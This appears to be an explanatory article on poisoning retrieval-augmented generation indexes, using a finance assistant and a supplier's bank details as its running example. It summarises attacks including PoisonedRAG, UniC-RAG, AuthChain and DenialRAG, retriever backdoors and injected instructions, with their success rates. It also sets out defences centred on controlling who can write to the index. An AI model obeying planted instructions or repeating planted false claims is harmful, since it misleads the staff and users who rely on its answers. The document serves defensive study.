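# Poisoning of retrieval indexes: how planted text reaches AI answers, and how control of write access limits it

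## How answering from an index works, and what it means to poison one

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions in which software fetches relevant text from a store of documents and a language model writes an answer from that text. Companies use it for staff assistants, customer support and search over their own records, and web products such as Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews work the same way. Its main attraction is that the documents can change without anyone retraining the model. A model's training data ends at some date and does not include a company's private files, but with retrieval, a new price list takes effect once it enters the store.

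The same property makes the store worth attacking. Anyone who can get a document into it may be able to change what the assistant tells people without modifying the model. Security researchers call this poisoning, and most of what a defender needs to know about it follows from how text gets from a document into an answer.

### One question, followed through the system

Suppose a manufacturing company has an assistant for its finance staff. The assistant draws on documents copied from three sources: a finance wiki, a shared drive of contracts, and the mailbox where suppliers send invoices. A clerk who has to pay a supplier, Northgate Packaging, asks the assistant for Northgate's bank details.

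Much of the work happens before the user types a question. Ingestion copies a document from a source, cuts it into passages (engineers also say "chunks"), and adds them to the index, the searchable store. *How Amazon Bedrock knowledge bases work*, the documentation for Amazon's hosted RAG service, sets out the usual order. The service converts the document to text, splits the text into passages, turns each passage into a list of numbers, and writes the numbers to the index with a link back to the original document.

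Documents are indexed as short passages. AWS's *How content chunking works for knowledge bases* gives Bedrock's default length as about 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with sentences kept whole. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide gives a default of 800 tokens, with each passage repeating 400 tokens of the one before, so nearly every sentence of a long file appears in two passages. With either default, a forty-page contract becomes dozens of entries, each ranked separately for retrieval. One altered paragraph in a long, otherwise sound wiki page can therefore determine an answer.

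The list of numbers, called an embedding, represents the meaning of a text, so texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. OpenAI illustrates this with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence that dates the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the question but scores 65% for similarity of meaning. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% for shared words but 28% for similarity of meaning.

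When the clerk asks about Northgate, the retriever, the component that ranks passages, makes an embedding of the question and compares it with every passage in the index. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score as

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where Q is the question, T is a passage, f_Q and f_T are the models that produce the embeddings, and Sim is a measure of closeness such as cosine similarity. The retriever returns the top-k, the k passages with the highest scores. Bedrock returns up to five by default, AWS notes in its configuration guide, and OpenAI's service returns up to ten. Some systems add a score for shared words or rephrase the question before searching. Nothing in the formula depends on who wrote T, or when, or whether T is true. A passage about Northgate's bank account scores well because it is about Northgate's bank account.

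Last, the software puts the top-k passages into the prompt next to the question, and the model writes the reply. If a passage contradicts what the model learned in training, the model often follows the passage, as long as it is coherent and sounds authoritative (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026, *DenialRAG*). Operators want this, since a new document should override outdated training data. The same paper points to evidence that newer and stronger models may resist more, because they check retrieved claims against their own knowledge. That doesn't help the clerk much, because no model learned Northgate's account number in training, so it has nothing to check the passages against.

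The newest systems retrieve passages more than once. In agentic search, which Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) describe in *Backdoor in the Loop*, the model writes follow-up queries based on what it has already retrieved and decides when to stop. An early passage can therefore influence which passages the retriever returns later.

### Planted text and the people who can write it

Now suppose that someone adds a paragraph to the wiki's supplier page, giving a different account number for Northgate. That paragraph is planted text, which a person writes into a source so that the retriever will return it and the answer will change. The clerk's question is the target question, the one whose answer the attacker wants to change. Zou and colleagues give commercial and financial examples, such as which brand to buy or whether a company faces bankruptcy. An attacker may also target a whole subject, such as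 anything staff might ask about Northgate. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks on questions fixed in advance from attacks on a family of future questions, because a defence that works for a known question may not work for the others.

The paragraph could have come from any of the index's effective writers, meaning everyone whose text can end up in the index by any route, including accounts that write to it directly. The administrator might count only the dozen people in finance who can edit the wiki, but this company's effective writers also include everyone who can save a file to the shared drive, whoever holds the credentials of the ingestion software, and anyone in the world with an email account, because the invoice mailbox feeds the same index.

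Poisoning an index depends mainly on write access, the ability to add or change text. Read access matters much less, and the attacker whom Zou and colleagues study cannot see any document in the index. Schneider (2026), in *RAG security*, says that security teams routinely filter what users type but let documents through unchecked as internal data. He sells security assessments and offers this as an impression from practice, not a survey finding, though it matches how most of these products divide the work.

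### Three places to poison

Planting text in the index is one of three ways to corrupt a RAG system. An attacker can also target the language model's training data or the retriever.

Poisoning the training data means getting text into the enormous collection a developer uses to train the model. This takes surprisingly few documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The experiment assumes an attacker who can already alter the training data, so it does not test how hard it is to get that access.

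Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much work it would take to poison pretraining data with comments posted under web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from a large web crawl. Of the comments they inserted in simulation, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to clean training data. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wants 250 documents to get through would have to post on between 100,000 and a million pages. They judge that feasible with automated posting. The attacker must then wait for a developer to train a model on that crawl and release it, and for the target company to adopt it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that poisoning the later stages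 of training requires access inside the developer's pipeline.

The effects were also far less specific than making a model give a particular account number for Northgate. Souly and colleagues made models respond to a trigger with gibberish. Graf and colleagues shifted a model's preference between rivals such as Boeing and Airbus, and later instruction training weakened that shift more in larger models.

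The retriever is itself a trained model, and many operators download a ready-made one. Someone who controls its training can build in a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) describes a retriever that gives accurate results for ordinary questions but returns the attacker's passages when the question contains the trigger, a natural grammatical mistake. That attack also needs the passages to be in the index. Xu, Hua and Xiao's altered retriever needs no planted passages, because it pushes an existing, unchanged document into the results or keeps useful ones out. Both attacks require the victim to install a tampered retriever, so operators can protect themselves by choosing carefully where they get it, whereas controlling who writes the documents does not stop the second attack.

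Poisoning the index takes less than either. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from data poisoning because the training data and the retriever stay unchanged. *ToxicRAG* (2026) likewise notes that nobody has to retrain the model that writes the answer. In the stricter of the two settings that Zou and colleagues test, the attacker can neither query the language model nor inspect the retriever. Zhurekbay and colleagues limit the attacker further, to a single document of at most 100 words and no access to the model, the retriever, the operator's instructions or anyone's session. Their attacker knows the question, the right answer and the wrong answer he wants. A dishonest former employee of Northgate would know as much and could email such a document to the invoice mailbox, and the next ingestion run would add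 it to the index.

Xu, Hua and Xiao argue that planting text can be difficult in practice. Their example is a company that indexes published scientific papers or official technical documentation. An attacker can download the same documents but cannot change the company's curated copy. The argument helps to motivate their own attack on the retriever, but it is sound for an index like this one. An index is hard to poison when almost no one can get text into it, and a tampered retriever may well be the larger worry for its operator. The claim that attacking the index takes the least access holds for systems that take in text from many people, as the finance assistant does.

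Research on attacks has concentrated on the index. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, the attack acts first on the stored documents in 42 and on retrieval in only five. Only four of the 56 defence papers work mainly on the stored documents, by protecting their integrity or tracking where they came from. These counts don't measure how often real attackers choose each route, but they suggest that an operator will find less published help with controlling what enters the index than with filtering what comes out.

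### False claims and hidden instructions

Planted text can carry a false claim or an instruction. The paragraph with the wrong account number makes a false claim. It is addressed to the clerk and reads like any other wiki page. Prompt injection hides instructions to the model in material it was only meant to read. An attacker using it against Northgate's customer would address the assistant, telling it what to reply or leave out.

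Injected instructions can do more kinds of damage than false claims because they need not concern the target question. In 2024, researchers showed that a message in a Slack channel could make Slack's assistant produce a phishing link. A false claim mostly affects answers about its subject, but it is much harder to recognise because injection detectors look for commands and a false claim contains none.

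*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) presents a small model tuned to spot instructions in retrieved text and also tests it on passages from PoisonedRAG. One of these passages gives the wrong number of episodes for a season of a television show, in fluent prose that contains no instructions. The detector caught 14.3% of such passages before tuning and 0.7% after. The paper states that the detector cannot check facts. Zou and colleagues write that one reason an attacker would do better with plain statements is that injected instructions are easy to detect.

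A scanner for hidden instructions therefore protects against only one of the two kinds of planted text. The wording of the Northgate paragraph doesn't show that it was planted. To detect it, someone has to compare the number with a record kept elsewhere or find out who wrote the paragraph.

Index poisoning and instructions hidden in retrieved text can reach a model by the same route. The survey by Xu, Zhang and colleagues has a separate class for instructions in retrieved text, but it classifies several attacks that plant commands as poisoning of the stored documents, because the attacker acts on those documents first. Limits on write access work against both, whatever the planted text contains.

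### Why a citation makes it worse

RAG assistants usually show where an answer came from. AWS's *Knowledge bases for Amazon Bedrock* describes this traceability as a way to improve transparency and reduce invented answers. It does help against invention. If a model makes up an account number, a clerk who follows the reference will not find the number on the page.

Relying on a cited source backfires when the source contains planted text. The clerk sees an account number beside the name of the company's own wiki page on supplier payments. The reference is accurate, since the passage came from that page, so the clerk may naturally assume that the finance department stands behind the number. If the clerk is careful and opens the page, the same number is there, which seems to confirm the wrong answer. Many readers will see only the file's name. Answers from OpenAI's tool include references to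 files, but the tool returns the search results only if the developer asks for them, according to OpenAI's *File search* guide.

### From search rankings to written answers

People tampered with documents to raise their search rankings long before RAG existed. Between 2020 and 2022, several research groups showed that small edits to a passage could change its rank for one or a few questions. In October 2023, Zhong and colleagues instead inserted new passages, using a retriever's own scores to tune each one to come up for a broad range of questions, including ones the attacker had never seen. With 50 such passages, they misled one widely used retriever on more than 94% of questions about financial documents.

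The attack worked far less well on other retrievers, some of which needed 500 inserted passages before it succeeded on half of the questions. Plain keyword search was unaffected. The passages read unnaturally, and they failed against retrievers other than the one they were tuned on. They mostly degraded search results without producing an answer the attacker had chosen, and Zou and colleagues later found them ineffective at making a language model give one.

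PoisonedRAG, which appeared as a preprint in February 2024 and at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, closed that gap with readable passages that both rank for a target question and contain the attacker's answer. It reported success on about 90% of target questions, using five passages for each. Most later work has tried to do the same with fewer passages. By August 2026, Zhurekbay and colleagues could compare their own attack with four published ones that need only a single document.

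## How planted text gets retrieved and changes the answer

The wrong account number on the finance wiki misleads the clerk only if the retriever selects the planted paragraph from everything in the index and the model repeats the paragraph's number in its answer. An attacker can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the other.

### What planted text has to outrank

The retriever gives each passage T a similarity score S(Q, T) for the question Q and keeps the k passages with the highest scores. If D is the set of passages in the index, the model reads

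E(Q; D) = the k passages T in D with the highest S(Q, T)

Planting adds a set of texts, Γ, and the retriever now chooses from D ∪ Γ, the old passages and the new ones together. Let s_k stand for the score of the k-th best legitimate passage for this question. Leaving ties aside, the retriever returns a single planted text P exactly when

S(Q, P) > s_k

So the planted text only has to score higher than the passage in k-th place. Suppose the clerk's assistant retrieves five passages, and a planted paragraph about Northgate's bank details scores 0.70. The scores in this table are invented.

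| State of the index | Five best legitimate scores | Score to beat | Planted text at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 0.82, 0.79, 0.74, 0.71, 0.66 | 0.66 | Retrieved, in fifth place |
| After adding a million unrelated passages, none above 0.30 | 0.82, 0.79, 0.74, 0.71, 0.66 | 0.66 | Retrieved, in fifth place |
| After adding three good passages on the subject, at 0.80, 0.77 and 0.73 | 0.82, 0.80, 0.79, 0.77, 0.74 | 0.74 | Not retrieved |
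| With only one good passage on the subject | 0.82, 0.51, 0.48, 0.47, 0.45 | 0.45 | Retrieved, in second place |

Adding a million canteen menus and parking rules to the index doesn't change the fifth-best score, because none of them is closer to the question than the passages already there. Adding three more good pages about Northgate's account raises that score enough to keep the planted paragraph out. An operator should therefore expect the least protection on subjects the index barely covers, however large the index is.

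PoisonedRAG, an attack by Zou and colleagues, worked about as well on a large index as on smaller ones. Against an index of 21,015,324 passages from a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia, it succeeded on 95%, 100% and 94% of the questions in three target sets. Against indexes of between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts, it succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of the same three sets.

An attacker who plants several texts needs a higher score for each additional place in the results. The best planted text must beat the fifth-best legitimate passage, the next must beat the fourth-best, and so on. In the first row of the table, five planted texts that all score 0.70 would take only one place, since four legitimate passages score higher. Five that score 0.80 would take four places, and five that score 0.85 would take all five, leaving the model with no legitimate passage to read.

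Planted text that closely follows the wording of a question can outscore every honest page on the subject, however good, because honest pages answer questions without repeating them. Systems that add keyword matching or re-rank the results use a different score, but planted text still has to beat the k-th best passage on that score to be retrieved.

The attacker has to guess how people will word their questions, but in tests by Zou and colleagues the attack usually succeeded even when the wording changed. They had GPT-4 reword each target question five ways and left the planted texts as they were. On one set of questions, the planted texts' share of the retrieved texts fell from 96% to 83%, and the attack success rate fell from 97% to 87%. On another, the share fell from 89% to 70% and the success rate from 91% to 79%. They tried rewording as a defence, but the test also measures what happens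 when someone asks a question in words the attacker did not expect.

Planted text also rarely affects answers to other questions. Across 1,000 questions that the attack did not target, the retriever returned planted text for 0.3%, or 0.9% when the attacker had tuned the text to the retriever. The untuned text changed none of the answers, and the tuned text changed 0.4%. An operator who tracks the assistant's overall accuracy would see almost no change.

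### Two conditions and a product

Zou and colleagues treat the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses the planted texts Γ so that the model gives the attacker's answer to as many target questions as possible when it reads what the retriever returns from D ∪ Γ. They derive two conditions for each planted text. The retrieval condition requires the text to be among the top-k passages for the target question. The generation condition requires the text to lead the model to the attacker's answer, which they test in practice by checking whether the model gives that answer when the planted text is the only passage it sees.

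Planted text must be retrieved and must then change the answer, and these two conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question will score very well in retrieval but give the model no false answer to use, while one written only to persuade may differ too much from the question to be retrieved. PoisonedRAG therefore gives each planted text one part that matches the question and another that carries the false answer.

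For an operator, the conditions turn into a simple rule:

chance of a changed answer = chance of exposure × chance of change given exposure

Exposure means that the retriever returns planted text and the model reads it. If the system would not otherwise give the attacker's answer, the probability that it does is the probability of exposure multiplied by the probability that the model gives that answer once exposed. For example, if the retriever returns the planted paragraph for 60% of the ways staff ask about Northgate, and the model repeats the wrong number in half of those cases, 30% of the answers are wrong. Halving either probability halves the share of wrong answers. Controlling who can write to the sources reduces exposure, while a more sceptical model or prompt reduces the chance that the model repeats the planted answer.

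The chance of change given exposure depends on how much planted text the model reads. Zou and colleagues measured this directly by fixing how many of the five passages in the prompt were planted. On Natural Questions, a public set of questions answerable from Wikipedia, the results were as follows:

| Planted passages among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |

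The first planted passage raises the chance of a changed answer the most, and the second raises it more than the remaining three combined. To use these figures in the product rule, an operator has to weight them by how often each number of planted passages is retrieved. Suppose that, over many wordings of a question, the retriever returns no planted text 20% of the time, one planted passage 30% of the time and two 50% of the time. The chance of a changed answer is then 0.30 × 0.48 + 0.50 × 0.76, or about 52%. Exposure is 80%, so the chance of a changed answer given exposure is about 66%.

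An attack's success rate is the rate at which the retriever finds the planted text multiplied by the rate at which the retrieved text changes the answer. An operator can't tell from the success rate alone which of the two to work on. An attack that succeeds 50% of the time because the retriever finds the text only half the time calls for a different response from one whose text is always retrieved but changes the answer half the time.

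### What PoisonedRAG tested

Zou and colleagues used three public collections of questions, each with its own index. The Natural Questions index has 2,681,468 texts and the HotpotQA index has 5,233,329, all from Wikipedia. HotpotQA questions often need facts from more than one article. The MS-MARCO index has 8,841,823 texts from web pages gathered through the Bing search engine. The researchers drew 100 target questions with short factual answers from each collection. GPT-4 made up a wrong answer for each question, and the researchers checked by hand that it was wrong.

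The researchers planted five texts per question, each containing a false passage of about 30 words, and set the retriever to return five texts. Eight language models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and versions of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, wrote answers. An attack counted as a success if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the reply.

When PaLM 2 wrote the answers and the attacker knew nothing about the retriever, the attack succeeded on 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Across all eight models and all three collections, the success rate for an attacker with no knowledge of the retriever ranged from 88% to 99%.

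Two features of the design raise these figures. The attacker planted as many texts as the retriever returned, so planted text could fill the whole prompt, and on Natural Questions it made up 96% of the retrieved texts on average. In most cases the model had little or no legitimate text to weigh against the false answer. The system also made mistakes before the attack, answering only 70% of the target questions correctly on Natural Questions, 80% on HotpotQA and 83% on MS-MARCO, so some of the attack's successes replaced one wrong answer with another.

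Counting a reply as a success when it contains the attacker's answer has a smaller effect on the results. On Natural Questions, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 was 97% by this automatic check and 92% when people judged the replies. In one reply that the check counted as a success, GPT-4 said the false answer was true in an alternate universe and then gave the real one.

### What happens when one condition fails

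Zou and colleagues compared PoisonedRAG with other kinds of planted text, again using five planted texts per question. Some of these other kinds meet only one of the two conditions, which shows what each condition contributes. Each cell below gives the share of the five retrieved texts that were planted, then the attack success rate.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
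| The question alone | 100% / 3% | 100% / 6% | 100% / 2% |
| Passages tuned only for retrieval (Zhong and colleagues' method) | 99% / 1% | 100% / 1% | 97% / 3% |
| Text tuned only to steer a model | 0% / 2% | 0% / 1% | 0% / 2% |
| An instruction to give the attacker's answer | 73% / 62% | 99% / 93% | 75% / 71% |
| A plain false article | 48% / 69% | 99% / 100% | 36% / 57% |
| PoisonedRAG, retriever unknown | 96% / 97% | 100% / 99% | 89% / 91% |
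| PoisonedRAG, retriever known | 100% / 97% | 100% / 94% | 94% / 90% |

Planted text that contained only the question was retrieved every time but almost never produced the attacker's answer, since it gave no answer. If copies of the question fill all five places, though, they push out every legitimate passage and leave the model with nothing to answer from. The researchers tuned the text in the third row to make a model state the attacker's answer, but the retriever never picked it.

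The most instructive row for a defender is the plain false article, which states the wrong answer in ordinary prose with no further effort to get it retrieved. On HotpotQA it did as well as the full attack, because the retriever returned it anyway. On Natural Questions it made up fewer than half of the retrieved passages but still changed 69% of the answers, which fits the finding that one or two planted passages in five are often enough to change the answer. On MS-MARCO it made up about a third of the retrieved passages and changed 57% of the answers.

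Someone who knows nothing about embeddings can therefore change the answers to a good share of questions by writing a convincing false page on a subject. An outdated page that an honest employee leaves in place can have the same effect, although the experiment did not test that case.

Comparisons with the instruction row need care because Zou and colleagues put the target question inside the instruction to help the retriever find it. An attacker using ordinary prompt injection may not think to do this, and without it the instruction's exposure would probably have been lower.

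### What knowing the retriever adds

In a black-box test, the attacker cannot inspect the retriever. In a white-box test, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when the retriever is public. Zou and colleagues give the example of ChatRTX, an NVIDIA product that uses a public retriever by default. With the parameters, an attacker can compute the retriever's score for a draft of the planted text and reword the draft until the score rises.

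On MS-MARCO, this raised planted text's share of the retrieved places from 89% to 94%, but the success rate barely changed, going from 91% to 90%. On HotpotQA, where the black-box version already took every place, the success rate fell from 99% to 94%.

The untuned text was already retrieved so often that tuning could add little, and changing words to suit the retriever can damage the text's meaning. When exactly one of the five passages was planted, the tuned version succeeded on 40% of Natural Questions targets and 35% of MS-MARCO targets, compared with 48% and 44% for the untuned version. Zou and colleagues suggest that including the question in the planted text also helps persuade the model, and the tuned version loses some of that effect.

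With all three retrievers tested, the black-box attack's success rate stayed between 95% and 97% on Natural Questions and between 83% and 91% on MS-MARCO. Keeping the choice of embedding model secret therefore does little to protect any single question. It does more against attackers who want one text to be retrieved for many questions, since the known methods for that depend on the retriever's parameters.

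### One text for many questions

PoisonedRAG needs new texts for every question. At five texts each, an attacker would have to plant 10,000 to affect 2,000 questions, and somebody might notice. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *UniC-RAG* that they affected 2,000 questions with 100 texts, or one for every 20 questions.

Their method sorts the questions into groups of similar meaning and tunes one text to sit close to a whole group. The groups have to be about the same size, since a text tuned to a large and varied group matches none of its questions well. The researchers measured one factor of the product rule, retrieval success, which is the share of questions for which at least one planted text reaches the top-k. They also measured attack success, the share for which the system then does what the attacker wants. With 100 planted texts and between 500 and 2,000 questions, both were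 above 90%. An attack succeeds only if the retriever returns a planted text, so the other factor, the chance of change given exposure, was also above 90%.

A planted text that is retrieved for many questions cannot hold a different false answer for each, so the attacker picks one outcome for all of them. Geng and colleagues tested three: a link to a site the attacker controls, a harmful computer command, and a refusal to answer. By default, their texts use injected instructions to produce these outcomes. Against Northgate's customer, such an attack would probably make the assistant send finance staff to a phishing page whatever they ask, or stop answering. To make the assistant give a wrong account number for one particular supplier, the attacker would need the other kind of attack.

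This attack requires more than PoisonedRAG does. Geng and colleagues assume that the attacker has access to the retriever's parameters and a list of the questions to attack, though they also consider an attacker who writes texts for substitute questions and hopes they work on the real ones. The attacker does not need to see the index, and a large index gives no more protection than it did against PoisonedRAG. One of the four test collections was a Wikipedia index of 47,778,385 passages. A hundred new pages would stand out in a finance wiki's edit history, but a hundred emails to an invoice mailbox might go unnoticed.

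### A single document

Other researchers have instead studied how much one document can do. A single text can fill only one of the five retrieved places, so the model will usually read it beside four legitimate passages. Zou and colleagues' figure of 48% for one planted passage in five is a fair starting point.

Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot Dominance*, tried to raise that figure with an attack called AuthChain, which supports the false answer with invented citations to experts or institutions. They aimed it at questions that depend on relations between several facts, which earlier attacks had handled badly. They report markedly higher success than earlier methods on six models.

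Zhurekbay and colleagues later tested AuthChain against their own attack, DenialRAG, and three others, each limited to one document. They used the same three question collections and eight models, and had the retriever return five passages. They also kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack, so every success replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Here are the attack success rates on Natural Questions for five of the models:

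| Planted text | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false claim | 68% | 33% | 55% | 46% | 49% |
| Invented citations (AuthChain) | 87% | 51% | 60% | 38% | 48% |
| Injected instruction | 50% | 41% | 92% | 54% | 34% |
| Claim that newer records changed the answer | 77% | 44% | 82% | 76% | 60% |
| Denial of the right answer (DenialRAG) | 89% | 55% | 69% | 44% | 60% |

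AuthChain, which uses invented citations, beat the plain claim by 19 points on Mistral-7B, a small open model. It had no advantage on GPT-5.5, where it succeeded 38% of the time on Natural Questions, against 46% for the plain claim, and the two had nearly identical rates on the other two collections. No attack was strongest in every test. On HotpotQA questions, the injected instruction succeeded 99% of the time on GPT-5.2 but only 35% of the time on DeepSeek's model.

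Newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.2 gave the attacker's answer more often than the older GPT-4o in all 15 combinations of attack and question collection. GPT-5.5 gave it less often than GPT-5.2 in 14 of the 15 and equally often in the other, but the attack that used the claim about newer records still succeeded against it on 69% to 91% of questions. Upgrading the model can therefore raise or lower the risk, and an operator cannot tell which without testing.

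### Text that denies the right answer

PoisonedRAG sometimes failed because the planted text mentioned the correct answer. One text claimed that a chemical had been renamed and gave both names, and GPT-3.5 answered with the real one. Zou and colleagues suggested leaving the correct answer out. Most later single-document attacks omitted it or mentioned it only indirectly, because their designers believed that naming it would prompt the model to use what it had learned in training.

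DenialRAG instead tests planted text that presents the correct answer as a mistake and gives a reason to prefer the false one. The model then receives a passage in which someone appears to have already noticed and settled the disagreement.

To test whether the denial mattered, Zhurekbay and colleagues removed it and left a text that only asserted the false answer. Averaged over four models, this text succeeded on 58.5% of the Natural Questions targets, 64.2% of the HotpotQA targets and 52.0% of the MS-MARCO targets, compared with 79.0%, 76.8% and 70.2% for the full text. A correction that did not name the right answer fell in between, at 70.8%, 70.2% and 58.5%. They think naming the right answer in the denial helps because it rejects the answer the model would otherwise give.

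The experiment compares only final success rates, so it cannot fully separate the effect of persuasion from that of retrieval. Removing the denial changes the text's words and embedding, so the retriever may return it more or less often. Persuasion is still the more likely cause of most of the gap, because every version starts with the question, which should keep retrieval rates high.

A DenialRAG attacker has to know the correct answer in order to deny it, which is harder for a private fact than for a public one. The planted text is also easier for a reviewer to notice, because a page that explicitly rejects the company's actual account number stands out more than one that only states a different number.

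### Why a model follows planted text beside the correct passage

Many of the highest success rates come from cases where the model did not receive the correct passage. When planted text fills all five places, the model has no legitimate passage to compare it with. Even a single planted text pushes out one legitimate passage, which may be the one with the answer. The 70% accuracy on Natural Questions before the attack also suggests that, for some questions, the legitimate passages did not contain a usable answer.

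In the remaining, harder cases, the model receives both the right answer and the wrong one, and it sometimes chooses correctly. In one of Zou and colleagues' failed attacks, GPT-4 received planted text along with a legitimate passage naming William Chatterton Dix as the writer of the carol "What Child Is This?", and it answered Dix. But with one planted passage among five, the attack still succeeded 48% of the time on Natural Questions and 54% on HotpotQA.

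Planted text changes answers partly because of the operator's own instructions. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the prompt told the model to answer from the supplied passages and to admit ignorance if they did not contain the answer. Most operators want something similar, but such an instruction gives the model no reason to distrust one passage more than another. Changing the instructions has a large effect on some models. When Zhurekbay and colleagues added sceptical instructions to the prompt, the injected instruction's success rate on GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 16%, while DenialRAG's on Mistral-7B fell only from 89% to 86%.

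Retrieved passages usually reach the model as plain text, without a record of who wrote them or how closely anyone controls the source, so they give the model little help in deciding which to trust. Planted text even has an advantage, because its author wrote it to answer one question directly. It is clearer and easier for the model to use than a legitimate passage that may be a slice of a long contract mentioning the account number in a payment clause.

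Some planted text also gives the model a reason to discard the correct passage. If it includes a claim that older records are out of date, the correct passage looks like one of those records and so seems to support the attacker's version. That may be why this approach did best on GPT-5.5. The model can't check the claim against a date or revision history unless the operator puts one in the prompt.

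What the model learned in training can break the tie. Zhurekbay and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model may settle a conflict between a passage and what it learned in training well before it writes its answer. Training helps only with facts that appear in the training data. The questions in all of these experiments are about public matters such as television series, songs and chemistry, so a model may already know many of the answers.

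The model has no such help with Northgate's account number. If it receives both the wiki page with the real number and the planted paragraph, it can choose between them only by how they are written. Planted text that reaches the model could therefore be more likely to change the answer for private facts than in the published figures, although none of these experiments measured this. A model that reports both numbers and points out the conflict would help the clerk more than one that picks a number.

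## What reported success rates say about a real system

An attack success rate is the result of one test, for which the researchers chose the questions, index, retriever and model and defined success. An operator who reads that an attack works 97% of the time needs to know how closely the test resembled their own system. The table compares PoisonedRAG's main test with the finance assistant that answers questions about Northgate.

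| What to check | PoisonedRAG's main test | The finance assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Planted texts per question, against passages retrieved | Five and five | Perhaps one and five |
| Competing passages | Often only one with the right answer | The real supplier page, contracts, old invoices |
| Document length and cutting | Short texts, each stored whole | Long wiki pages cut into passages, short emails stored whole |
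| Wording of the question | Exactly what the attacker expected | Whatever the clerk types |
| Retriever | Embeddings only | Perhaps keyword search or re-ranking as well |
| Model | GPT-4, PaLM 2 and others of their generation | Whatever the company runs today |
| Right answers before the attack | 70% to 83% | Unknown until someone measures it |
| Scoring | The reply contains the attacker's answer | The clerk pays the wrong account |

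### When planted text fills every place

As in PoisonedRAG's own tests, an attacker who plants as many texts as the retriever returns can supply almost all the retrieved passages. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 published attacks and seven defences under the same conditions, with GPT-4o-mini answering from five retrieved passages. They measured retrieval with an F1 score, which combines the share of retrieved passages that are planted with the share of planted texts that are retrieved. PoisonedRAG scored 1.00 on HotpotQA, so the attacker must have planted five texts and the retriever must have returned all of them. On Natural Questions it scored 0.96, or about 4.8 planted passages out of five on average.

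PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of the Natural Questions targets, compared with the 97% that Zou and colleagues had reported. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of models. The attacker uses a language model to write the false passages, and the success rate against the same system rose to 84% when GPT-4.1 wrote them instead of GPT-4o-mini. A published rate therefore depends partly on the attacker's model, which the system's operator does not control.

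Planting fewer texts lowers the attack's success rate. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) gave Llama-3-8B five passages for each of 100 HotpotQA questions. The attacker's answer appeared in 96 replies with five planted texts per question and in 60 with one.

The legitimate passages matter as well. Zhang and colleagues made two larger versions of each index, adding five correct texts per target question to one and 30 to the other. These are the results on Natural Questions for PoisonedRAG and for CorruptRAG-AK, an attack which claims that newer records have changed the answer:

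| Correct texts added per question | Right answers, no attack | PoisonedRAG: attacker's answer | PoisonedRAG: right answer | CorruptRAG-AK: attacker's answer | CorruptRAG-AK: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 62% | 27% | 88% | 4% |
| 5 | 98% | 11% | 65% | 50% | 36% |
| 30 | 98% | 3% | 89% | 20% | 74% |

After the smaller addition put 500 texts into an index of 2.7 million, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11%, although planted text still held about 2.4 of the five retrieved places on average. In the earlier test by Zou and colleagues, two planted passages in five changed 76% of the answers. The two tests used different models, but the other passages the model read also differed. For most questions, the original Natural Questions index returns only one passage with the right answer, while the enlarged index returns several. Retrieving more passages from the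 original index did not help, because the extra ones were mostly irrelevant.

An operator should treat the drop to 11% as close to a best case, because the researchers put the target question, word for word, at the start of every correct text they added. The same technique helps planted text rank. Ordinary company pages don't do this, although a help page headed with the clerk's question would come close.

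The success rate also leaves out some of the damage. With five correct texts added, PoisonedRAG produced the attacker's answer for 11% of the questions, but correct answers fell from 98% to 65%. For the remaining 24%, the system gave neither the attacker's answer nor the correct one. CorruptRAG-AK did much better than PoisonedRAG on the same index without taking more places among the retrieved texts (its F1 score was 0.40, against 0.48), so its advantage came from its texts' effect on the model's answers.

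### Confundo, a test with one planted text

Most of these tests store the planted text whole and then ask exactly the question that the attacker prepared for. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set up systems closer to those that companies run. They tried several settings on sample questions, as an operator would, and kept the most accurate, which used passages of 128 tokens and three passages per question. The attacker planted one text per question inside a longer, harmless-looking document. The answering models were Llama3-8b and Qwen3-8b, two small open models, and one of the three question collections was about the Harry Potter books.

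Four earlier attacks, including PoisonedRAG and AuthChain, did far worse under these conditions than in their original tests. AuthChain, the strongest of the four, succeeded on 54% of the Harry Potter questions with Llama3-8b.

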